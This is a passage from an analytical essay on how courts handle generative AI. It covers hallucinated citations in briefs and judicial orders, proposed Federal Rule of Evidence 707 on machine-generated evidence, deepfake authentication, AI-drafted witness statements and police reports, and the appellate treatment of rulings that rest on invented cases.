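The best compromise is probably to have courts' electronic filing systems run the simplest check, which is whether the cited cases exist. Free websites can already show this for most cases. When someone submits a brief, the system could tell them which citations it couldn't find. This would have caught the two invented cases in Arizona, but probably not the real cases that didn't contain what the man claimed.

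### Certified citations

Florida's May 2026 rule requires filers to state that they have verified their citations. One objection is that lawyers already promise this when they sign a filing. People may also sign the new statement without reading it, as with any standard form.

A separate certification that the citations are accurate could still make a difference. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who didn't check a citation can argue about what a reasonable inquiry required. But if the lawyer also signed that certification without looking at any of the citations, it had no basis, so the failure is harder to call an oversight and a court can more easily find bad faith.

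Courts could require a copy of every authority cited in a brief, so that lawyers would have to find each case before filing. After the Sixth Circuit became suspicious in *Farris*, it ordered the lawyer to supply such copies from Westlaw or Lexis, and to explain who wrote the briefs and how anyone had checked them. The copies would have to come from a reliable database, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied texts that ChatGPT had invented. Requiring Westlaw or Lexis would burden people who can't afford them, so courts would need to accept copies from free databases too.

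### Whether sanctions deter

Numbers wrote in *Fivehouse* that courts will have to impose harsher penalties than reprimands, because false citations persist despite the publicity. That assumes lawyers weigh the risk of punishment when they decide whether to check their citations.

A rough calculation shows when a fine would matter to a lawyer who weighed it against the time saved by not checking citations. A brief with 30 citations takes about five hours to check and, at a 2% error rate per citation, has about a 45% chance of containing an error. If the lawyer values an hour at $200, skipping the check saves $1,000. A $5,000 fine then outweighs the saving only if courts catch more than 44% of faulty briefs. If the lawyer would also have to pay the opponent $17,200, as in *Ibach*, courts would need to catch only about 10%.

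Damage to a lawyer's career could matter more than either payment, but the lawyers in *Ibach* and *Barber* both filed more false citations after the problem had come to light. Fear of punishment evidently wasn't enough to stop them. A routine in which someone else opens every cited case before filing may prevent such lapses more effectively.

The number of known cases doesn't show whether sanctions work. Suppose courts identify 200 faulty filings in one year and 400 the next. If the number of filings prepared with AI rose from 100,000 to 400,000, the rate of faulty filings fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. If it rose only to 150,000, the rate increased to about 0.27%. Nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI. Better models, rather than sanctions, could also explain the apparent decline during 2026.

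Florida's rule makes a better test possible. Researchers could draw random samples of briefs filed before and after it took effect, check every citation, and do the same in a state that didn't change its rules. If false citations fell more in Florida, the rule would be a likely reason. The samples would also include errors that no opponent or judge had noticed.

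## Offering model output as evidence

A party can also offer a model's output as proof of a fact, such as the size of a loss. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, a beneficiary claimed that the trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas and invested the money. The beneficiary's expert witness used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his estimate of the loss. He couldn't remember what he had asked it, name the sources behind its answer or explain how Copilot worked.

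The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

The highest figure was only about 0.3% above the lowest, but the calculation has one right answer once someone has decided how to treat dividends and fees. Copilot may have made different assumptions each time, found different price data, or produced plausible figures without calculating anything. The expert could not rule out any of these for his own figure.

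Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method, which is New York's usual test for scientific evidence. The judge rejected the damages estimate, partly for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

Many current chatbots do arithmetic by writing and running a short program, so three computers today might well give the same figure. Their agreement would be some evidence that the arithmetic was right, but all three answers could still rest on the same wrong assumption about dividends.

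### The gap in the federal rules

The expert in *Weber* could at least be questioned in court, but a party in federal court may be able to offer a model's conclusion without calling any expert.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an expert opinion must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, and it comes from reliable principles and methods reliably applied to the case. If an expert relies on a model, the court examines that reliance under the same rule. But Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when nobody testifies as an expert. One of his examples is a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed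 the button" and has no idea how the system works.

To authenticate a model's output under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the output is genuine. This can mean evidence that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing, so no witness has to come to court. The opponent can still object that the information is unreliable, but neither rule requires the party to meet the much higher standard of reliability that Rule 702 sets for experts.

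The hearsay rules probably don't help either, because they cover only people's statements.

Under the current rules, an opponent can still argue that the employee with the facial recognition match is really giving an expert opinion, because Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department told the committee that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. A careful judge might well do so, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge could also admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

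### Proposed Rule 707

The committee voted 8 to 1 on 2 May 2025 to publish a new rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The 2025 text, quoted in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness presented it. A court could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

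Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. One dispute was whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said it had not arisen in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought it was time for a rule. In criminal cases, prosecutors would probably offer much of this evidence and defendants would have to answer it, which may explain some of the disagreement.

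Many commenters criticised the term "machine-generated", which could cover faxes, emails and data copied from a phone. Owens distinguished copying data from analysing it. When investigators use Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, to make an exact copy, the copy may not need an expert. If they then use an AI tool to identify the key contacts from the messages, the tool is doing an expert's job.

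Some critics thought the rule might make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Under the 2025 version, a party could have tried to prove reliability with documents alone, leaving the opponent with nobody to cross-examine. A party whose expert would testify poorly might have preferred this.

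Others wanted standards written for machines. A submission quoted in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* said that judges shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, answered that separate standards would subject the same output to one test when offered through an expert and another when offered without one.

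Capra prepared three redrafts for the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026, and members preferred the middle option.

| | 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Machine-generated evidence | A product of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | A reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to establish admissibility; other proof only in exceptional circumstances |
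| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the committee's note | Required |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof |

Borrowing from a 2020 federal statute, the redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Shapiro objected that the Justice Department uses a different definition, and that many tools already common in court combine AI with other technology.

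The redraft answers part of the Washington Legal Foundation's objection, because an expert would normally have to satisfy the judge before the jury saw the output. But the party could still show the output to the jury without calling that expert. Roth assumed that the expert could explain the system to the judge in an affidavit, as experts sometimes do now. In its draft note, the committee recognises that the output would be harder to attack without the expert at trial, and suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Capra's third version would have avoided the problem by requiring the expert to testify at trial, but Rule 707 would then have added little to Rule 702.

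The redraft was different enough that the committee would have had to publish it for comment again. Members decided to hear from technologists and practising lawyers first, in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the purpose of the symposium was to evaluate whether the AI rules were needed and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the project has run into concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing"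 it. Federal judges therefore still have to work with the existing rules.

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), which covers media fabricated with generative AI and offered as genuine. A party who calls a recording a deepfake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one. The party offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, and a witness who recognises the people in it would not ordinarily be enough. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce the initial evidence if deepfakes are undetectable. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), Capra has suggested clues such as inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who responded had faced a deepfake challenge. That is a reason to wait before adopting the rule, but the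 survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge described a case in which a confidential informant's fabricated recording had led to another person's indictment, though nobody has established that the informant used AI.

### A summary of financial records

Suppose a wholesaler sues its former finance manager for diverting money. It gives a language model two years of ledgers and bank statements, containing 6,000 payments, and asks which ones benefited the manager without serving the business. The model lists 68 payments totalling $410,000. The wholesaler offers the list at trial through the paralegal who typed the request, and calls no accountant. Under the May 2026 redraft, the judge would have to go through these points:

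| Part of the redraft | How it applies to the list |
|---|---|
| Would Rule 702 cover this from a witness? | Probably. Adding up payments takes no expertise, but judging their business purpose takes an accountant's skill. |
| Is it a product of AI? | Probably. A summary is not an obvious "prediction" or "recommendation", but the model did decide which payments to list. |
| Will it help the jury? | Yes. Jurors can't go through 6,000 payments in court. |
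| Does it rest on sufficient facts or data? | Only if the records were complete and the model processed all of them. |
| Are the principles and methods reliable? | Unknown without tests on similar accounts. |
| Did the model apply them reliably here? | Unknown until someone compares the list with the records. |
| Is there an expert? | No. The paralegal can't explain the system, so the wholesaler needs an expert or an exceptional reason not to have one. |
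| Did the manager get reasonable notice? | Only if there was a fair opportunity to test the list before trial. |
| Can the court accept the result without proof? | No. Courts do that for facts such as a distance on Google Maps. |

The judge should exclude the list as it stands. If the wholesaler only wanted to prove how much it had paid to a named company, it could instead use Rule 1006, which allows a summary of records too voluminous to examine in court, provided that the other side can inspect the originals. The list is a problem because the model classified each payment by purpose.

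To show that the data were sufficient, the wholesaler could compare the number and total value of the payments the model processed with the bank's figures. Proof that someone uploaded the files would not be enough, because a tool that uses retrieval may have given the model only some of the passages. The wholesaler would also have to identify the source of the model's information about who owned the companies that received the money. If the ledgers don't record ownership, the model's answer may be a guess based on similar names.

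Validation means testing the system on cases where someone already knows the right answer. The draft note recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, so a good score on a general accounting exam would count for little. An accountant could classify a few thousand payments from comparable businesses by hand and compare the results with the model's.

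The judge would also need to know which error rate the test measured. Suppose the model catches 95% of improper payments and wrongly lists 0.5% of proper ones. If 40 of the wholesaler's 6,000 payments were improper, the model would list about 38 of them, along with about 30 proper payments. It would have classified 99.5% of all the payments correctly, but about 44% of the 68 on its list would be wrong, so a jury that heard only the first figure would greatly overestimate the list's accuracy.

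A small test can't establish that a model's error rate is low. If the model made no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen payments, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 60 mistakes in 6,000 payments.

The draft note also tells judges to review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. In this case the wholesaler should have kept:

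- the files exactly as it supplied them;
- the full request and any standing instructions;
- the name, version and settings of the model;
- the unedited answer, with its date;
- every other attempt at the same task.

The other attempts matter because a party could run the request ten times and offer only the answer with the highest total. The wholesaler might try to withhold the other answers by claiming they are protected work product. That claim would be weaker once the wholesaler offered one answer as evidence, because the manager can't judge whether that answer is typical without seeing the rest.

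Repeated runs can show which payments appear on the list every time and which appear only sometimes. The wholesaler should use the same version of the model for these runs, but the vendor may update or withdraw it before trial. The manager could then test only something similar. Payments that appear every time could still be listed by mistake, so the wholesaler would need both repeated runs and validation.

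The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert raises the question of what kind. An accountant can say whether the 68 payments were improper, but not how the model picked them. A computer scientist can explain how such models generally work, but probably can't say why this one chose a particular payment. According to the draft note, there may be some systems that nobody can explain, and courts should usually exclude their output. A party can overcome this exclusion by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show, for instance with validation studies, that it makes few errors. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) described the same exception in December, but did not yet say that an expert had to make this showing.

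The wholesaler could more easily hire an accountant to compare each of the 68 payments with the invoices, drop any that are proper, and testify about the rest. At 15 minutes per payment, this would take 17 hours. The accountant's opinion would then rest on the invoices, and Rule 702 would apply in the ordinary way. The model would have helped to find the payments, but its output wouldn't serve as proof. The accountant wouldn't find improper payments that the model missed, but those omissions would favour the manager.

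Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* imagines a fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced accounting report to contradict the government's theory. A defendant who couldn't afford 17 hours of an accountant's time might have no other way to analyse the records, and the redraft would probably exclude the report unless the court paid for an expert. That seems a real drawback of the presumption, although an unreliable report could also hurt the defendant if the prosecution discredited it in front of the jury.

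### Testimony written with a model

Sometimes a model writes part of the testimony of an expert or other witness who can be cross-examined. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. To defend the law, the state's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it. He explained that he had left notes to himself to add citations, and that GPT-4o had apparently generated citations in response. He stood by the points the citations were meant to support.

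Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock had not meant to mislead anyone, but excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and the judge concluded that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court. Her ruling was stricter than letting a lawyer correct a brief, but the difference makes sense, because a judge can read the cases in a brief and ignore the lawyer's opinion of them, while an expert's opinion is useful only if the judge can trust the expert. The exclusion did the state little harm, because Provinzino refused to block the law anyway.

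Provinzino also suggested that the reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask witnesses whether they used AI to draft a declaration and what they did to verify it.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales bars AI-written content in ordinary witnesses' statements and requires experts to get its permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report. In England and Wales, rules already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure there, proposed that lawyers declare that nobody used AI to generate the content of a trial witness statement. Using AI to rephrase or strengthen the evidence would count as generating content. Experts would have to identify any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription.

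These restrictions guard against small changes of wording that can significantly alter a statement's meaning. If a witness says "I think the car was going quite fast" and a model changes this to "the car was speeding", the statement loses the witness's doubt and adds a claim about the speed limit. The witness may not notice when signing. Reading the changed version could also alter what the witness remembers by the time of trial. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, false details in AI-generated police reports changed what readers remembered.

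Lawyers made the same kinds of changes long before chatbots, and courts tolerated many of them. A ban may also be especially hard on people writing in a second language, who can benefit greatly from help with wording. A better rule for them might be to record the witness's own spoken account first and keep the recording. The other side could then check whether the written version changed anything important.

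### A statement in a dead man's voice

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed the judge and forgave Horcasitas. Wales wrote the speech herself and used AI to recreate her brother's face and voice.

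Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI", and called the forgiveness genuine. Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the most the law allowed in the circumstances. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

In *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing. It found the synthetic parts of the video unreliable because they presented what the sister imagined as if it came directly from the victim. The figure in the video said that AI had recreated it, but also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey, and the court held that no disclaimer could cure the error. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) notes that the court did not object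 to the genuine footage in the same video.

The decision surprised some people who had thought the video harmless. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reported after the sentencing that Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in litigation, had seen no major legal problem, partly because the video was shown to a judge and not a jury. Lang's comments suggest that a judge who knows exactly how a video was made can still respond to it as if the victim had spoken.

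It is less clear that the video made the sentence longer. The figure asked for no particular punishment, and a message of forgiveness might help a defendant. Wales said the judge spoke for about half an hour and that critics had reduced this to a soundbite. The court acknowledged it couldn't tell precisely how the video affected the sentence, but said the video had undoubtedly played a role.

The words always expressed Wales's belief about her brother. She plans to read them again at the new sentencing, where the judge will hear them as her belief.

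### When a model-drafted police report comes in

A police report that a language model drafts in an officer's voice also attributes words to the officer that the officer may never have chosen, though the officer can at least correct the draft before signing. A federal prosecutor generally can't use the report in place of the officer's testimony, but it can still reach the jury if the officer testifies.

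If the officer has forgotten the incident, the prosecutor can ask to have the report read aloud as a recorded recollection under Rule 803(5). The officer must have made or adopted the report while the memory was fresh, and the report must accurately reflect what the officer knew. An officer who admits signing without reading can't meet these requirements, but one who says "I always review my drafts" might persuade the judge, even if the review missed a false sentence. The defence should therefore ask how the officer reviewed this particular report before the judge rules.

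A court can also admit the report when the officer's testimony contradicts it. Before 1 December 2026, Rule 801 generally let a jury treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under oath at a hearing or similar proceeding. The amended rule drops that condition for witnesses who testify and face cross-examination. Suppose a model adds a nonexistent knife to a report, the officer signs it, and then truthfully testifies at trial that there was no knife. The prosecutor could now offer the sentence in the report as evidence that there was one. The change also helps a defendant when the officer wrote something favourable in the report but remembers it differently in court.

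Police reports probably matter most before or after trial. Most of the evidence rules don't apply to warrant applications, bail hearings, grand jury proceedings or sentencing, so a judge or grand jury can rely on a report without hearing from the officer. If an officer copies a model's false statement into a sworn application for a search warrant, the defendant can challenge the warrant under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The defendant must show that the officer included the falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the application would have failed without it. Carelessness isn't enough, so the warrant would probably stand if the officer read the draft but overlooked the false statement. A court might find that signing an unread draft was reckless.

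A defence lawyer who wants to test a report first has to learn, from a notice on the page or by asking, that a model drafted it. The lawyer can then request the recording, the first draft if the department kept one, and the log of who edited what. Comparing these may show that a sentence in the report matches nothing on the recording and was already in the first draft. The lawyer can ask the officer about that sentence, which may still be true because the officer may have seen something the microphone missed.

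The order of questions at trial could also matter. If the lawyer first asks the officer to describe the stop without looking at the report, the answers show what the officer remembers, whereas an officer who sees the report first could repeat it. The lawyer can then go through the report's important sentences and ask whether the officer saw each thing, heard it from somebody or found it in the draft. If the officer used the report to refresh their memory, Rule 612 generally entitles the defence to inspect it and ask about it.

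### Confronting a machine

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court held in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) that if someone doesn't testify at trial, prosecutors generally can't use that person's testimonial statements, such as an account given to police for a prosecution, unless the person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. A signed police report is usually testimonial, so the prosecution can't have a different officer read it out.

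When the officer who signed the report does testify, the right to confront witnesses gives the defendant only limited protection. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a witness who could no longer remember why he had identified his attacker was still available for cross-examination. By that reasoning, cross-examining an officer who signed a model's draft and remembers little of the incident would probably satisfy the Constitution. The defendant could expose the officer's poor memory, and the jury would decide how much weight to give the report.

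The right to confront witnesses is hard to apply to a model's own output. American courts have generally held that a machine is not a witness. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a marker placed automatically on a Google Earth map was not hearsay, because the program, not a person, made the assertion. That reasoning works better for coordinates, which anyone can check, than for a model's conclusion that a suspect's messages show planning, which resembles a detective's testimony.

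Since nobody can question a program under oath, a defendant would need other ways to attack its conclusion. The draft note to Rule 707 mentions several, including expert testimony, contradictory data and inconsistent answers from the same system. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences. Judge Schopf's test on three computers in *Weber* shows how much even brief access can reveal. Without a rule, a defendant has to persuade each judge to order access, and a vendor may resist to protect its trade secrets.

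The prosecution also can't avoid the confrontation right by passing people's statements through a model. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't have an expert tell the jury what an absent laboratory analyst reported, if the analyst's statements are testimonial. Suppose a model condenses 30 police interviews into a page, and a detective testifying as an expert repeats that page. The people interviewed made the statements, so the defendant can object just as if the detective had read from the transcripts. The objection may succeed even if the detective relies on the page without repeating it. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about this, but that most seem to read *Smith* as barring an expert from relying on such statements at all.

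## False citations in court orders and how they are corrected

A judge who spots an invented case in a brief can ignore it. If the judge misses it and repeats it in an order, the parties must obey a ruling based partly on law that doesn't exist, and lawyers in other cases may cite that ruling.

### Two ways into a ruling

Many American state judges rely on proposed orders, which are draft rulings that one party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. An invented case in that lawyer's brief can pass straight into the ruling. The opposing lawyer is best placed to notice, because they receive the brief and often the proposed order too. The judge also has two chances to look the case up, but may assume that the opposing lawyer would have objected to a false citation. A judge who writes a ruling without a proposed order can also copy a false citation from a brief.

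Errors can also enter an order through the judge's own staff. If a law clerk or intern drafts an opinion with a model, the parties don't see it until the court issues it, so only the people in the judge's office can catch an error before then. Afterwards, the losing side has a strong reason to check the cited cases. The parties also know who is in the lawsuit and what evidence they filed, so they can spot an invented plaintiff or witness that an outsider would miss.

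### Orders that repeated a lawyer's citations

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce because her husband had notified her only by publishing a notice. The trial court refused, relying on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the court's order. On appeal, the wife pointed out the false citations. The lawyer didn't address them in the response brief, where 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

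The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, cancelling its legal effect, and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. The judges suspected AI but made "no factual finding as to who (or what)" put the cases in the order, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The post's author had never before seen a court point out that a judge had included such a citation.

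A California appeal court left an order in place even though it found that the lower court had been wrong to rely on invented law. In *Torres v. Munoz* (2026), a man wanted shared custody of a dog he had owned with his former partner. The partner's lawyer cited two cases. "Twigg" was invented, and "Teegarden" was real but was cited incorrectly and didn't support the lawyer's point. A San Diego family court commissioner refused shared custody. The man's own lawyer then drafted the written order and copied both cases into it.

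According to AALRR, a California law firm, the man's lawyer first raised the invented law while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed because the opening brief was late. The partner's lawyer insisted that the cases were "legitimate" and supplied a replacement citation for Twigg, which was also false. She later said that Twigg came from a Reddit thread her client had relied on. At oral argument she admitted using AI for legal research and said that both cases might have come from it.

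The appeals court held that a judge abuses their discretion by relying "in material part" on fictional cases. It still let the order stand because the man could have objected in the trial court and his lawyer had submitted the order without checking it. According to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026), the court also warned judges to verify authorities before they sign.

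The Georgia Supreme Court reached a different result in the case of Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring and for other crimes. In September 2025 the trial court denied her a new trial, in an order that a prosecutor had largely prepared. The order's false citations came up at oral argument in March 2026, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DA’s office given 10 days to explain made-up case law* (2026) reports. The prosecutor told the justices that she didn't believe the citations were in the version she had submitted, and that somebody had revised it. The justices replied that the same cases appeared in her briefs.

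Nine days later the prosecutor admitted drafting the briefs and the proposed order with AI, without verifying the cases. The order had at least nine citations that were invented or didn't support the point. She identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court briefs. In the majority opinion in *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one not prepared by either side's lawyers. The justices also ordered the state to produce everything it had sent the trial court about the proposed order, which may show who added what.

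Payne's conviction remains in place while she waits for the new order. The justices complained that the false citations had "sidetracked" them from deciding her appeal. They didn't discuss in their opinion whether her lawyers had objected in time or whether the denial of a new trial was correct, so the false citations alone were enough to undo the order.

Another Georgia order predated the warning in *Payne*. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided in June 2026, the state's Court of Appeals found that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted an order that misquoted cases and cited at least one hallucinated case. The order also ignored binding Georgia precedent and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. According to Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, the court called it "regrettable" that the trial judge had caught none of this. Berman doesn't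 say whether the order stood. Ignoring binding precedent is a serious error on its own, so the outcome may not have depended on the hallucinated case.

Sometimes a judge relies on an invented case even after the opponent objects. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked a Fresno court for an order protecting her son from his father. The judge cited a fictitious case that a lawyer had submitted, although opposing counsel had "directly and swiftly" pointed out the errors (Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*). Charlotin lists the ruling as reversed and sent back, with AI use implied rather than admitted.

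### The CorMedix opinion

Two federal judges have admitted that their staff used AI in preparing rulings that contained errors. The first ruling came on 30 June 2025, when Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July, a lawyer for the company wrote to the judge that the opinion misstated the outcomes of real cases and attributed quotations to them that they didn't contain. By then, lawyers in another securities lawsuit had cited the opinion to support their argument.

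Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. The court noted on its docket, the public list of filings, that it had entered the opinion in error and would issue another. In October Neals told the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had issued the draft before the usual review.

### Judge Wingate's orders

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. The order contained many false statements. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that aren't in the law, and cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite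 fabricated parties*. The order also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. The court then replaced the order with a corrected version, still dated 20 July, and removed the original from public view. When the state asked for the original back, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". In October, Grassley (2025), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned the judge about the errors.

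Wingate (2025) replied in a letter dated 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and that an early draft had then gone onto the docket without the usual review. Wingate wrote that the court had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information, not an error in its core legal reasoning.

But the corrected order still cited a federal appeals decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that doesn't exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate doesn't mention it in his letter. He admits that the clerk used AI on the first draft but doesn't say whether the tool invented this case.

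In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocked parts of the law while the lawsuit continued. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court's clerk told both sides to be ready to argue whether the judge should be replaced. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer conceded at the hearing that the errors were serious but said, "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the first order.

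On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the earlier proceedings a "botch job" and blamed the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A second judge joined the whole opinion, but the third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

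The invented parties and witnesses were in the July order, but the Fifth Circuit vacated the August injunction, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The decision therefore doesn't establish that invented material in an earlier order is enough to overturn a later one. The errors mattered more directly to the choice of judge, because they gave the Fifth Circuit reason to doubt how Wingate would handle the rest of the case. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate.

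### When an invented case should undo a ruling

American appeals courts normally uphold a correct ruling even if the judge gave a bad reason for it. Some lawyers call this the "tipsy coachman" rule, after a poem in which a drunken driver still gets the carriage home. In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeals court, argues that the rule shouldn't protect rulings that rest on invented cases. He wants California to reverse these rulings automatically, without asking whether the error did any harm, because he thinks a court can't judge a ruling's reasoning when it can't trust the authorities cited.

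An appeals court reviewing for harm ordinarily asks whether the error probably affected the result. In the Mississippi case, a Fifth Circuit judge similarly asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations hadn't affected the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. An appeals court may not reach that question, because a party who could have objected in the trial court but didn't usually forfeits the right to complain on appeal, as the dog's former co-owner did.

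These approaches can give different results even when the ruling was right. Suppose a woman sues over a car crash three years after it happened, when a statute allows only two. The judge correctly dismisses the case but cites an invented decision for the time limit. In another case, two owners dispute who should keep a dog, and the judge could lawfully favour either. The judge makes a sensible choice, but partly because of an invented case in which emotional stability came first.

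| Approach | Lawsuit filed too late | Dispute over the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | Stands if the loser failed to object in time | Stands if the loser failed to object in time |
| Review for harm | Stands, because the statute requires the same result | Depends on how much the invented case probably influenced the judge |
| Automatic reversal | Goes back, and the judge dismisses it again | Goes back, and the judge chooses again under real law |

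In the lawsuit that was filed late, automatic reversal wastes everyone's time, because the appeals court can read the statute and cite it. The woman may also pay for another round of litigation that she is certain to lose.

Mixon's proposal makes more sense for the decision about the dog. The law left that choice to the trial judge, so an appeals court can't look up the right answer and would have to guess what the judge would have done without the invented case. Having the judge decide again is more reliable, though a judge may be inclined to repeat the first decision.

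Automatic reversal could also reward carelessness. In *Torres*, the losing side's own lawyer put the false citations into the order. If false citations guaranteed a reversal, a losing lawyer could leave an invented case in a proposed order and use it later to get another hearing. Forfeiture prevents this, but it leaves a ruling based on invented law in force and punishes a client for what the lawyer missed. It is especially harsh on people without a lawyer, who may have had no practical way to tell that a case was fake or that the time to object was running out.

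The argument that a party forfeited its objection is weaker when the judge's staff made the error, because nobody can object to an order before seeing it. The losing parties in both federal cases complained about the errors after the rulings appeared. A party who stays silent for months after a ruling has less excuse for not objecting.

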